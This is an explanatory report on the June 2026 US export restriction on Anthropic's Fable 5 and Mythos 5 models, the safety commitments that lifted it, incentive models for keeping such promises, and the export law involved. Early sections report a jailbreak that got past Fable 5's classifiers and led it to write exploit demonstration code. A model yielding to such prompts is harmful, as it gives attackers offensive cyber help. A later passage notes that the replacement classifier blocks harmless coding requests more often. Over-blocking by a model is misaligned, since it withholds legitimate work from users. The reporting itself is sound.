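# AI safety commitments made to lift a government restriction: whether they bind and how long they last

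## The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models and the promises that ended it

Governments sometimes restrict what a company may sell, then lift the restriction once the company promises safer conduct. The sanction is revocable if the government keeps the power to reimpose it. The company makes a commitment, a stated promise to act in a certain way, and receives an assurance, usually only implied, that the restriction will stay lifted while it complies. In June 2026 the US government made such a bargain with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, after export controls had kept the company's two most capable models offline for 18 days.

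Regulators have struck similar bargains for decades, often with greater legal force. A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a judge can punish a breach. An agency consent order is the administrative equivalent. An enforceable undertaking is a written promise that a regulator accepts and can enforce under a statute. With a suspended penalty, the authority has already decided on or charged a penalty but holds it back while the company meets set conditions. In jawboning, officials press a private party with requests and threats without issuing a formal order. The June bargain shares features with several of these forms but fits none of them well, so it is not obvious whom it binds or for how long.

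### Release, letter and shutdown

Anthropic first shared its Mythos model in April 2026 with a limited group of companies and institutions because, it said, the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute more widely without too much risk (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). On June 9 the company released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for developers to offer their most capable models to the government for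 up to 30 days before trusted partners received them.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The technique led Fable 5 to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

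Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that officials gave it 90 minutes, in a 1 p.m. call, to take both models down over a "national security threat" and provided no further details. In either case, this was still jawboning, because officials were asking and had not yet issued an order.

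The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic must apply for a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted from Bloomberg in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the legal basis novel.

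Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that the letter did not explain why they were necessary, while a Reuters story published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern deploying the models. The two reports are probably compatible, because Lutnick named a general danger but, according to Anthropic, no specific finding about the models.

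Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The only way it saw to comply at once was to cut off everyone worldwide. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

### Two accounts of the cause

Officials complained mostly about Anthropic's attitude. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have imposed the controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes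 a senior official accusing Anthropic of "recklessness" and cites multiple sources who said the government had made clear beforehand that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order.

Some of the resentment was older. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to the company said Anthropic revoked that access without needing the threat.

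People on Anthropic's side deny that it refused anything. They told reporters that the first call contained a demand but no details, that senior staff engaged from the start, and that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and wrote that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also warned that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

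Anthropic later reported that in its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Officials, however, told Fox Business that the workaround opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

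The evidence on this point favors Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The officials quoted in the press made assertions but gave no test results. Even if the jailbreak was weak, that would not show that Anthropic handled the phone calls well. The only public evidence about how it handled them is anonymous recollections and a post by Sacks, who was not a neutral party.

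The dispute affects what could count as a remedy. Engineers can patch a technical flaw and test the patch, but a lack of seriousness is harder to fix with measurable steps. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, the answer might be an attitude fix after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

### How the controls came off

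Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and the two sides talked almost daily. Co-founder Tom Brown dealt with Lutnick while Amodei kept a hands-off role. People familiar with the talks said this arrangement reduced friction. They also told Wingrove and Metz that US officials had verbally promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed the government's security concerns.

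On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's efforts had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

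Four days later, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passes them to an older model. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier is the most concrete thing the government got, and Anthropic had already built it when the controls were lifted, while everything else in the bargain was still to be done.

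Anthropic wrote in that post that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its remaining domestic and foreign partners, although Lutnick had just ended the licence requirement. The company was letting officials keep a say in that expansion after the order had stopped giving them one.

### The promises side by side

Two lists of Anthropic's promises came out on June 30. Lutnick's letter listed three, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, which quoted from a copy that Reuters had seen. Anthropic published four. The lists cover overlapping subjects but do not match item for item.

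| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's post |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing risks | "Proactively detect and address security risks" in the models | Quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns; share the new safeguards so that officials can test them |
| Telling the government | Report "any malicious activity" | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse; hand over threat intelligence reports before publication; join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
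| New releases | "Work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases | Give designated agencies early access to models and safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help |
| Joint research | No separate promise | Dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research |
| Industry rules | Covered only by the general words "protocols and standards" | Work with government and competitors toward a shared, voluntary security standard |

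A fair test of these commitments is what evidence would prove a breach. For "work diligently" it is hard to think of any, short of Anthropic refusing to talk to officials. "Proactively detect and address" has no stated level of risk and no deadline. Taken literally, the duty to report "any malicious activity" would cover every ill-meant request to a product that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people. Officials surely did not want all of those reported, so someone has to decide which ones matter, and the quoted wording does not specify who.

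Parts of Anthropic's own list are more specific than Lutnick's wording. An outsider with access to the facts could check whether an agency received a model before its broad release, whether a threat report reached officials before the public, or whether Anthropic joined the clearinghouse. Other parts are as vague as his. The company promised "expanded" access without saying for how many days, and a "significant" amount of computing power without giving a figure. The shared standard is a goal that depends on competitors.

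Lutnick's version of the promises and Anthropic's published version both cover future models, but on different terms. The promise Lutnick recorded on June 26 covered only the two existing models. By June 30 his version covered "Mythos, Fable, and future models", with no limit on which future models or for how many years. Anthropic promised early access only for models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security", and it did not say who decides whether a model qualifies. If Anthropic considers a new model a modest upgrade, that model could fall under Lutnick's version but not Anthropic's. The company's commitments on information sharing and research name no particular models, so they presumably apply to new ones too.

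Anthropic described the four commitments as partly existing work and partly new proposals, and pointed to nearly two years of earlier testing with government partners. Some of this work would likely have continued without any export control, which makes it harder to attribute Anthropic's later actions to the threat of one.

It is also unclear whether the four published commitments are the ones Lutnick had in mind. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane treats Anthropic's post as the operational detail behind the letter, but also notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. If a fuller private text exists, the public cannot check whether Anthropic has complied with it. In a September 2026 interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said, "They've done what we asked." Because the commitments are worded so loosely, his satisfaction may be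 the only test of compliance that matters.

### The right to change course

"I reserve the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", Lutnick wrote in the June 26 letter, "should circumstances change". He could also change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

He reworded the reservation in a June 30 letter, quoted in The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). He wrote that the Commerce Department may reconsider its decisions and "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances change "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The new wording gives this right to the department by name, so a successor could presumably use it. It also makes failure to keep the promises a ground for reimposing the restriction, whereas on June 26 the promises were separate from the reservation.

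The word "or" weakens the assurance considerably, because a company that keeps every promise can still have its models restricted again if circumstances change. Lutnick did not define which circumstances he meant. Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for reimposing the restriction, and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. So the government bound itself to very little. Anthropic committed to more, but the only penalty Lutnick attached to a broken promise was a possible new licence requirement, which he had reserved the right to impose anyway. He set no end date for the promises or for his right to reconsider.

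## Why a company would keep a promise made under threat

No court enforces the promises Anthropic made in June 2026, so the main outside pressure on the company to keep them is the prospect of another shutdown. But even the threat of a ruinous shutdown gives Anthropic little reason to comply if nobody would notice a breach, or if the company expects the restriction to return even if it keeps its promises.

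### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose a company has won relief from a restriction and decides once a year whether to keep its promise for another year. Five quantities matter:

- c, the cost of keeping the promise for the year, such as staff time and delayed releases
- L, the loss to the company if the restriction returns
- p, the chance that officials detect a breach
- r, the chance that the government acts on a breach it has detected
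- a, the chance that the restriction returns whatever the company does, perhaps because a new minister dislikes the company

If the company keeps the promise, it pays c and still loses L with probability a, so its expected cost is c + aL.

A company that breaks its promise saves c, the cost of keeping it, but loses L if the restriction returns. The restriction may return regardless of the breach, with probability a. Otherwise, it returns only if officials detect the breach (probability p) and then act on it (probability r). If the company breaks the promise, its expected loss from the restriction is therefore aL + (1 − a)·p·r·L.

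The term aL appears in both totals and cancels. Keeping the promise pays when

c < (1 − a) · p · r · L

The right-hand side is the most a promise can cost the company while the threat still gives it enough reason to keep the promise. Its terms are multiplied together, so a 20% fall in any one of them lowers that maximum by 20%.

A small change can reverse the company's decision. In an invented example, the loss L is $300 million, the chance of detection p is 0.5, and keeping the promise costs $50 million a year.

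| Invented case | a | r | Highest cost the threat supports | The $50m promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance keeps the company safe | 0 | 0.4 | $60m | Kept |
| The restriction may return anyway | 0.2 | 0.4 | $48m | Broken |
| The government is reluctant to act | 0 | 0.3 | $45m | Broken |

In the second case, the company expects to lose $110 million by keeping its promise and $108 million by breaking it. It is worse off than in the first case either way, but the extra risk gives it no reason to keep the promise, because doing so does not reduce that risk. With the other numbers as in the first case, the company stops complying once a rises above about 0.17 or r falls below about 0.33.

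The second and third cases look the same from outside, since in both a company fails to keep its promise, but they need different remedies. A reluctant government needs to show that it will punish breaches, while one that companies regard as arbitrary needs to show that it will leave compliant companies alone. If the latter responds to broken promises with more unpredictable threats, it will raise *a* and get even less compliance.

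### The assurance problem

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat gives someone a choice only if it comes with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works because the listener also understands that he will be safe if he stops. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop. That situation is the case a = 1 in the inequality, where the right-hand side is zero however large the loss.

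Schelling thought assurances were harder to give when a threat was meant to compel than when it was meant to deter. Deterrence aims to stop someone from starting something. The demand is usually clear, and each day that the other side stays back and nobody shoots confirms the assurance. Compellence, the word Schelling adopted, aims to make someone act. A person told to retreat has to know how far, and has to believe that a second demand will not follow the first. Schelling's example of a bad compellent demand was "cooperate", which he called "inexact and open-ended". Lutnick's request that Anthropic "work diligently" with the government has the same defect.

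Schelling also noticed that a crisis pushes the side making a threat to demand things the other side can do quickly, while good conduct takes months or years. To get lasting compliance, he wrote, the threatening side needs a pledge, a hostage, or a threat it can repeat. He cited a British account of bombing the villages of rebellious tribes, in which the terms included handing over hostages, partly so that the British could enforce the settlement later without bombing again. A revocable sanction is a repeatable threat. Its weakness is that the government can also reimpose it on a company that has kept its word.

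*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) sets out a theory of why power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so. A more powerful state can more easily carry out its threats, but it can also more easily come back with further demands after others comply. A reputation for restraint can make its assurances more credible, and a state earns that reputation by sticking to past bargains and not pressing those who complied. The paper quotes Iraq's foreign minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to UN weapons inspectors that however far Iraq went in meeting their demands, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again".

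They tested the theory in March 2018 on 1,028 American adults, who read about an imagined crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens to harass US forces in the region if it refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces there and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to contest the US military presence if the United States refused and if it gave in.

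Chinese military superiority raised belief in the threat by nearly half a point on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the assurance by about a fifth of a point. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Military superiority, on balance, also made them less willing to resist, because in this scenario it raised belief in the threat more than it lowered belief in the assurance. The researchers warn that this balance could reverse where people already believe the threat, since greater superiority would then add little to that belief and still weaken the assurance.

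Anthropic's position after June 2026 looks more like that last case, because the government had already carried out its threat once. But the experiment asked members of the public about a war, not executives about how many engineers to assign to a government liaison team, so it supports the direction of the effects much better than their size. A state can also refuse a demand openly, which is risky for a company within reach of its own government. Once the restriction is gone, a company can instead do a little less each quarter, so weak assurances are more likely to make its compliance fade than to make it refuse openly.

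In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) reports that strong states get what they demand only about a third of the time, and argues that targets often hold out because they expect to be punished even if they comply.

Companies that release new AI models every few months have a further reason to worry about conceding. Cebul and colleagues suggest that assurances matter most when future disputes are likely to resemble the present one, because giving in now shows the other side how the target will behave next time. A developer that accepts early government access for one model can expect the same request, perhaps a larger one, for its successor. If conceding invites bigger demands, c should include the burden of those demands as well as the engineers' time.

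Courts could in principle hold a government to its assurances, but they rarely get the chance when officials work through threats. Legal scholars disagree about whether agencies should work this way at all. Tim Wu argued in an essay that rule by threats can sometimes be better than formal rulemaking, and Brito (2014) replied that this thesis was wrong and dangerous. One standard objection, which Wu acknowledged, is that threats let an agency avoid judicial review. According to *Ruling by bullying*, an article on threats to regulate internet companies, legal standards on such threats emerged only when an affected third party sued or a company resisted, and both are rare. A company that has just given in to get its product back is unlikely to do either.

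### What pollution agreements add

Since the 1990s, economists have studied a bargain much like the June one. In it, a polluter promises to cut emissions so that legislators will not force it to. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator bargaining with a single firm while a law might or might not pass. They found that some agreement always leaves both sides better off than leaving the matter to the legislature. The more likely the law is to pass, the more pollution the firm agrees to cut. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but it may not.

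Agreement becomes less likely when several firms are involved, because each would like the others to do what is needed to head off the law. That problem hardly arises when an order names one company, as Lutnick's did. It could arise over the shared industry standard that Anthropic promised to work toward, since competitors would benefit from less government pressure without having contributed.

A firm may not keep an agreement it has made. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) takes the probability of legislation as given. Matthieu Glachant's *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004) lets the firm lobby against the law and also break the agreement, since almost no such agreement is legally binding. In Glachant's model, the regulator can respond to a breach only by starting the legislative process, which takes time.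 So the firm complies only if complying costs less than the threatened law would, including lobbying expenses and after discounting for the delay.

Discounting future losses can lead a company to break a promise it would otherwise keep. If the company counts a dollar lost next year as 80 cents today, the $60 million ceiling in the first invented case falls to $48 million, and the company no longer keeps the $50 million promise.

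In Glachant's model, a firm gains by signing any agreement, however strict, because either the terms cost it less than the law would, or it has no intention of complying and benefits from delaying the law. The regulator therefore learns very little from a signature. The temptation to sign is stronger when the restriction is already in force, as it was for Anthropic, because a promise then brings immediate relief. This is not evidence that Anthropic signed in bad faith, since a sincere company would also have signed.

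Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, found that agreements like these can serve society better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. But according to the 2004 paper, the threatened law is also the punishment for a breach, so a firm that can water down the law by lobbying has less to fear from breaking its promise.

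A government can strengthen the threat by limiting its own discretion. Xepapadeas (2004) modelled firms that shift over time toward whichever strategy pays better, and found that an industry can stabilise with only some firms complying. Full compliance is possible if the regulator commits in advance to specific probabilities of inspecting and of legislating, which amounts to publicly fixing p and r. Lutnick's open-ended reservation left both open.

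The size of the threatened loss also mattered in laboratory experiments. In *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010), the severity of a threatened tax was critical to the outcome, as was the opportunity to communicate.

A company can also keep only part of its promise, and *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) explains why that is attractive. In the model, the regulator has to spend effort to get a law passed, and spends less when the firm has already cut some of its pollution, because a law would then achieve less. The firm therefore makes some cuts voluntarily to weaken the threat of a law. The regulator then settles for a weaker agreement, and society ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing on its own.

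The same manoeuvre could weaken a promise made to lift a restriction. Suppose the $50 million promise in the first invented case has a visible part that costs $20 million, such as briefings for officials, and a less visible part that costs $30 million, such as internal monitoring. Suppose also that officials who enjoy the briefings have only a 0.1 chance of acting if they discover that the monitoring has lapsed. Keeping the whole promise costs the company $50 million, and breaking all of it has an expected cost of $60 million. The company's best option is to keep the briefings and drop the monitoring, which costs $20 million plus an expected $15 million, or $35 million in total. This partial compliance would also be hard to recognise, because the officials best placed to judge the company would be the ones who saw it keeping the visible part of its promise.

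### How the incentive changes with time

As customers build a model into their work, the company has more to lose from a shutdown, so L rises. The customers also have more to lose, and when they include government agencies, a shutdown would also harm the government threatening it, which lowers r. If L in the first case rises by half, to $450 million, while r falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the highest cost the threat would give the company reason to bear drops from $60 million to $45 million. The company would therefore have less reason to keep its promise, even though it would lose more in a shutdown.

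Which effect is stronger will vary from case to case, but in June the government seems to have been harmed somewhat by the restriction early on, since federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back.

Schelling's account of threats helps explain the fall in r. If a punishment must continue until the other side gives way, whoever imposes it has to be able to tolerate it for that long. He also remarked that the threat of using tanks to control a riot may not be credible because it is too severe. Taking a widely used AI model offline worldwide is a heavy response to a threat report that arrived a week late, and a company can reasonably guess that officials would overlook such a breach. A larger L does not help much if the government would use it only against the most serious breaches.

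New models also weaken old bargains because customers move to them. The model named in the restriction then earns less, so the company loses less if the restriction returns. If L in the first case fell to $100 million, the threat would support a promise costing at most $20 million. Extending the promise to future models, as Lutnick did in his June 30 letter, fixes this only if the threat also covers the models customers move to. An order written for two named models does not automatically cover a third, so officials would have to act again, and the company would estimate r from how willing it thought they were to do so.

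The company's cost of keeping a promise can rise or fall. Better automated testing might lower it. A promise of early access becomes more expensive if competitors start releasing models more often, because the company then loses more sales for each week it waits.

During a long period without government action, a company that complies will lower its estimate of a, which strengthens its incentive to keep the promise. But a company that has skipped part of its promise without any response will lower its estimate of p or r, which weakens the incentive. Since both companies see a government that does nothing, officials can show that they are restrained rather than inattentive only by responding visibly when a company breaks its promise, and at no other time. Cebul and colleagues add that a single striking act can establish a reputation, so one arbitrary order against a compliant company could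 undo the reassurance that years of restraint had given every other company watching.

### Promises a company would keep anyway

The inequality leaves out what a company gains from behaving well. Fleckinger and Glachant point to research on firms that cut pollution to win over customers, motivate workers and managers, or attract investors. Any such benefit reduces the net cost of keeping a promise. If keeping the $50 million promise earned the company $10 million in goodwill, the net cost would be $40 million, and the company would keep the promise in all three invented cases. If the goodwill were worth more than $50 million, the company would keep the promise without a threat.

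Staff may have more influence than customers over whether an AI developer keeps its promise. Researchers who joined because they worry about dangerous models may refuse to drop a safety test they believe in, or resign over it, which would hurt the company even if no official learned of the breach. They may also tell someone, which makes detection more likely. But their beliefs don't protect a promise they regard as pointless or as a political concession. Employees who thought the June jailbreak was trivial, for example, might put very little effort into extra reporting about similar ones.

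A company that values its reputation for honesty has a reason to keep even promises made under threat, but only if others can tell when it breaks them. If a promise is vague, the company can do less and still sincerely claim to have kept its word. Vagueness is also a risk for the company, because officials can decide that it fell short even when it did everything it thought it had promised.

The rule also assumes that the company weighs losses by their average size. A start-up that could not survive a second shutdown might keep a promise well above the ceiling, because it cannot spread the risk over many years.

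These other motives make it hard to tell whether a threat is working. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) reviews the view, held by some scholars, that voluntary pollution control works best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. A kept promise supports that view only if the company would have broken it without the threat. Anthropic's testing with government partners is weak evidence because it began well before the export controls. A better test would be whether a company, after officials have turned their attention elsewhere, still keeps a promise that is expensive, new to the company and unpopular with its staff. Anthropic's promise of computing power for government research might qualify if the amount is large, since the company can't use that computing power for its own models while officials are using it.

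## Restrictions that can be re-imposed: export letters and suspended penalties

The chance that a government acts on a broken promise, r, depends partly on how much work acting takes. The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with one is-informed letter. The licence requirement in such a letter applies as soon as the company receives the letter, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control agency, doesn't have to publish anything. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says officials send these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before they write a public rule.

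A suspended penalty also lets a regulator act quickly. In 2018 the Commerce Department reimposed a suspended export ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, then lifted it within three months. In 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the terms on which prosecutors had deferred a criminal case against it, but the company never stood trial.

### The law behind the June letter

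Lutnick cited two legal grounds on June 12, according to Mayer Brown. One was a provision on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Title 50 of the U.S. Code). It requires the President to run a process with several departments, including a period for public comment, to identify technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department then controls those technologies, and can start at once by "informing a person that a license is required for export".

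Congress therefore allowed a quick letter, but as the last step of a slower, more public process. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He said is-informed letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. He may well be right about the letter, but his account does not establish whether any earlier process had identified AI models as an emerging technology. Without that step, the provision gives Lutnick little support.

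Lutnick's other ground was a rule on military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says officials may require a licence under this rule when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries. Lutnick used it to restrict all foreign persons worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the choice odd and noted that he had not explained which military intelligence uses the models enabled. Mayer Brown was more sympathetic about the risk, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but found the worldwide reach unprecedented.

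A practical argument for that reach is that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a server in another country. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, argued that export controls do not suit online services, stressing how easily users can disguise their location. The same fact helps explain why officials who wanted an effective control would write a very broad one.

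Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but BIS reviews applications under the military intelligence rule with a presumption of denial, so the company had much better prospects in talks with Lutnick.

At the hearing, Kessler denied that a complaint from Amazon had caused the order. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the Commerce Department, CAISI, handled assessments. S&P Global reported no details of the evaluation's findings. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

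### How little a court could do

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. The *Administrative procedure* section of the 2018 act exempts export controls from both provisions. A company can still argue that officials acted beyond the powers Congress gave them (*ultra vires*), but it will rarely win.

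*Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, is the leading recent example. Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put it on a list of foreign companies that generally may not receive US exports, because it said the company used forced labour. Changji denied this and also argued that Congress had authorised the list for purposes such as controlling weapons and terrorism, and had mentioned human rights only in a separate clause.

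Judge Katsas wrote that Changji had to show a plain violation of a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. An ordinary misreading of the statute would not be enough. He quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Courts also owe the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security. Changji lost because the act lets the Commerce Secretary take "any other action" needed to carry it out, provided no law prohibits that action.

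The opinion would make some objections to the June letter much harder to win than others. Katsas doubted that a court could hear an *ultra vires* claim that the department had broken its own regulations, so an argument that Lutnick misread the regulatory definition of an export might fail at the outset. A challenger would do better to argue that the letter did something Congress had forbidden. Congress set one such limit in the emerging technology provision, under which the Secretary "may not control" certain material that another statute protects, including informational materials. Even if a judge accepted that an AI model's answers are informational materials, which is far from certain, Lutnick could rely on the military intelligence rule instead.

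### Whether using a model is exporting it

The June order treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export of the model. But users only send text and get text back, while Anthropic keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained system, on the servers it uses to run the model.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and use of the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Outputs might also count, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein found it far from clear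 that using the running model is an export.

The government's best argument for a blanket ban is that if nobody can predict which prompt will get past the safeguards, officials can keep a dangerous answer from a foreign military only by keeping all foreigners off the model. Rozenshtein wrote that the Commerce Department would have to defend such a ban on preventive grounds like these, so the legal question depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked. Hoefer (2026) wrote in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of harm may be too late.

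The *Harvard Law Review* essay predicted that the department would also point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it would be awkward for the company to deny that access can transfer something valuable.

BIS's own earlier guidance weighs against all this. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that letting someone use cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies relied on those opinions for years. BIS also explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it.

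The essay answers the distillation argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. With enough effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source from the object code, but the regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of slow and imperfect reconstruction does not make this an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with an AI model one.

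Congress has also acted as if the law had a gap. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. Crowell & Moring (2026) explained that BIS did not at the time consider providing cloud computing to be an export. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick likewise acknowledged in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

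This evidence would carry less weight in court than in an article. Changji had also relied on a pending bill, which would have added human rights abuses to the disputed provision, and Katsas replied that an unenacted bill creates no clear legal command. Even if enacted, the Senate bill might not settle the question for AI models. The think tank IAPS found in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text covers customers who rent basic computing infrastructure but not those who train models on a managed platform. Typing questions into Fable 5 is even less like renting basic infrastructure than training on a managed platform is.

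The critics have the better reading of the regulations, especially since Lutnick's letter named the models themselves rather than any particular dangerous output. A different rule might have given him a stronger legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) described controls on "U.S. persons" who help certain foreign military intelligence services, which apply even when the help involves no controlled item. Using those controls would avoid the argument about exports, but they would support an order aimed at those services and would not obviously justify cutting off a law firm in Canada.

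### Settling instead of suing

Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating. Changji was still on the export blacklist when it lost its appeal two years after the department listed it. A company also can't safely ignore a licence requirement while it waits for a ruling, because the people responsible for a wilful violation can face up to 20 years in prison.

Litigation is sometimes faster, as Anthropic knew from its other dispute with the government. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in California, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label and the order to agencies (Fortune, 2026). In a later order in the same case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,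 2026), Lin wrote of the government's justification, "The record is slim." But the exemption from the APA would have made it much harder to get a judge to examine the evidence behind an export order in the same way.

Because the dispute was settled, no court ruled on whether the June letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive cancelled. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm was not a neutral critic of Lutnick's terms.

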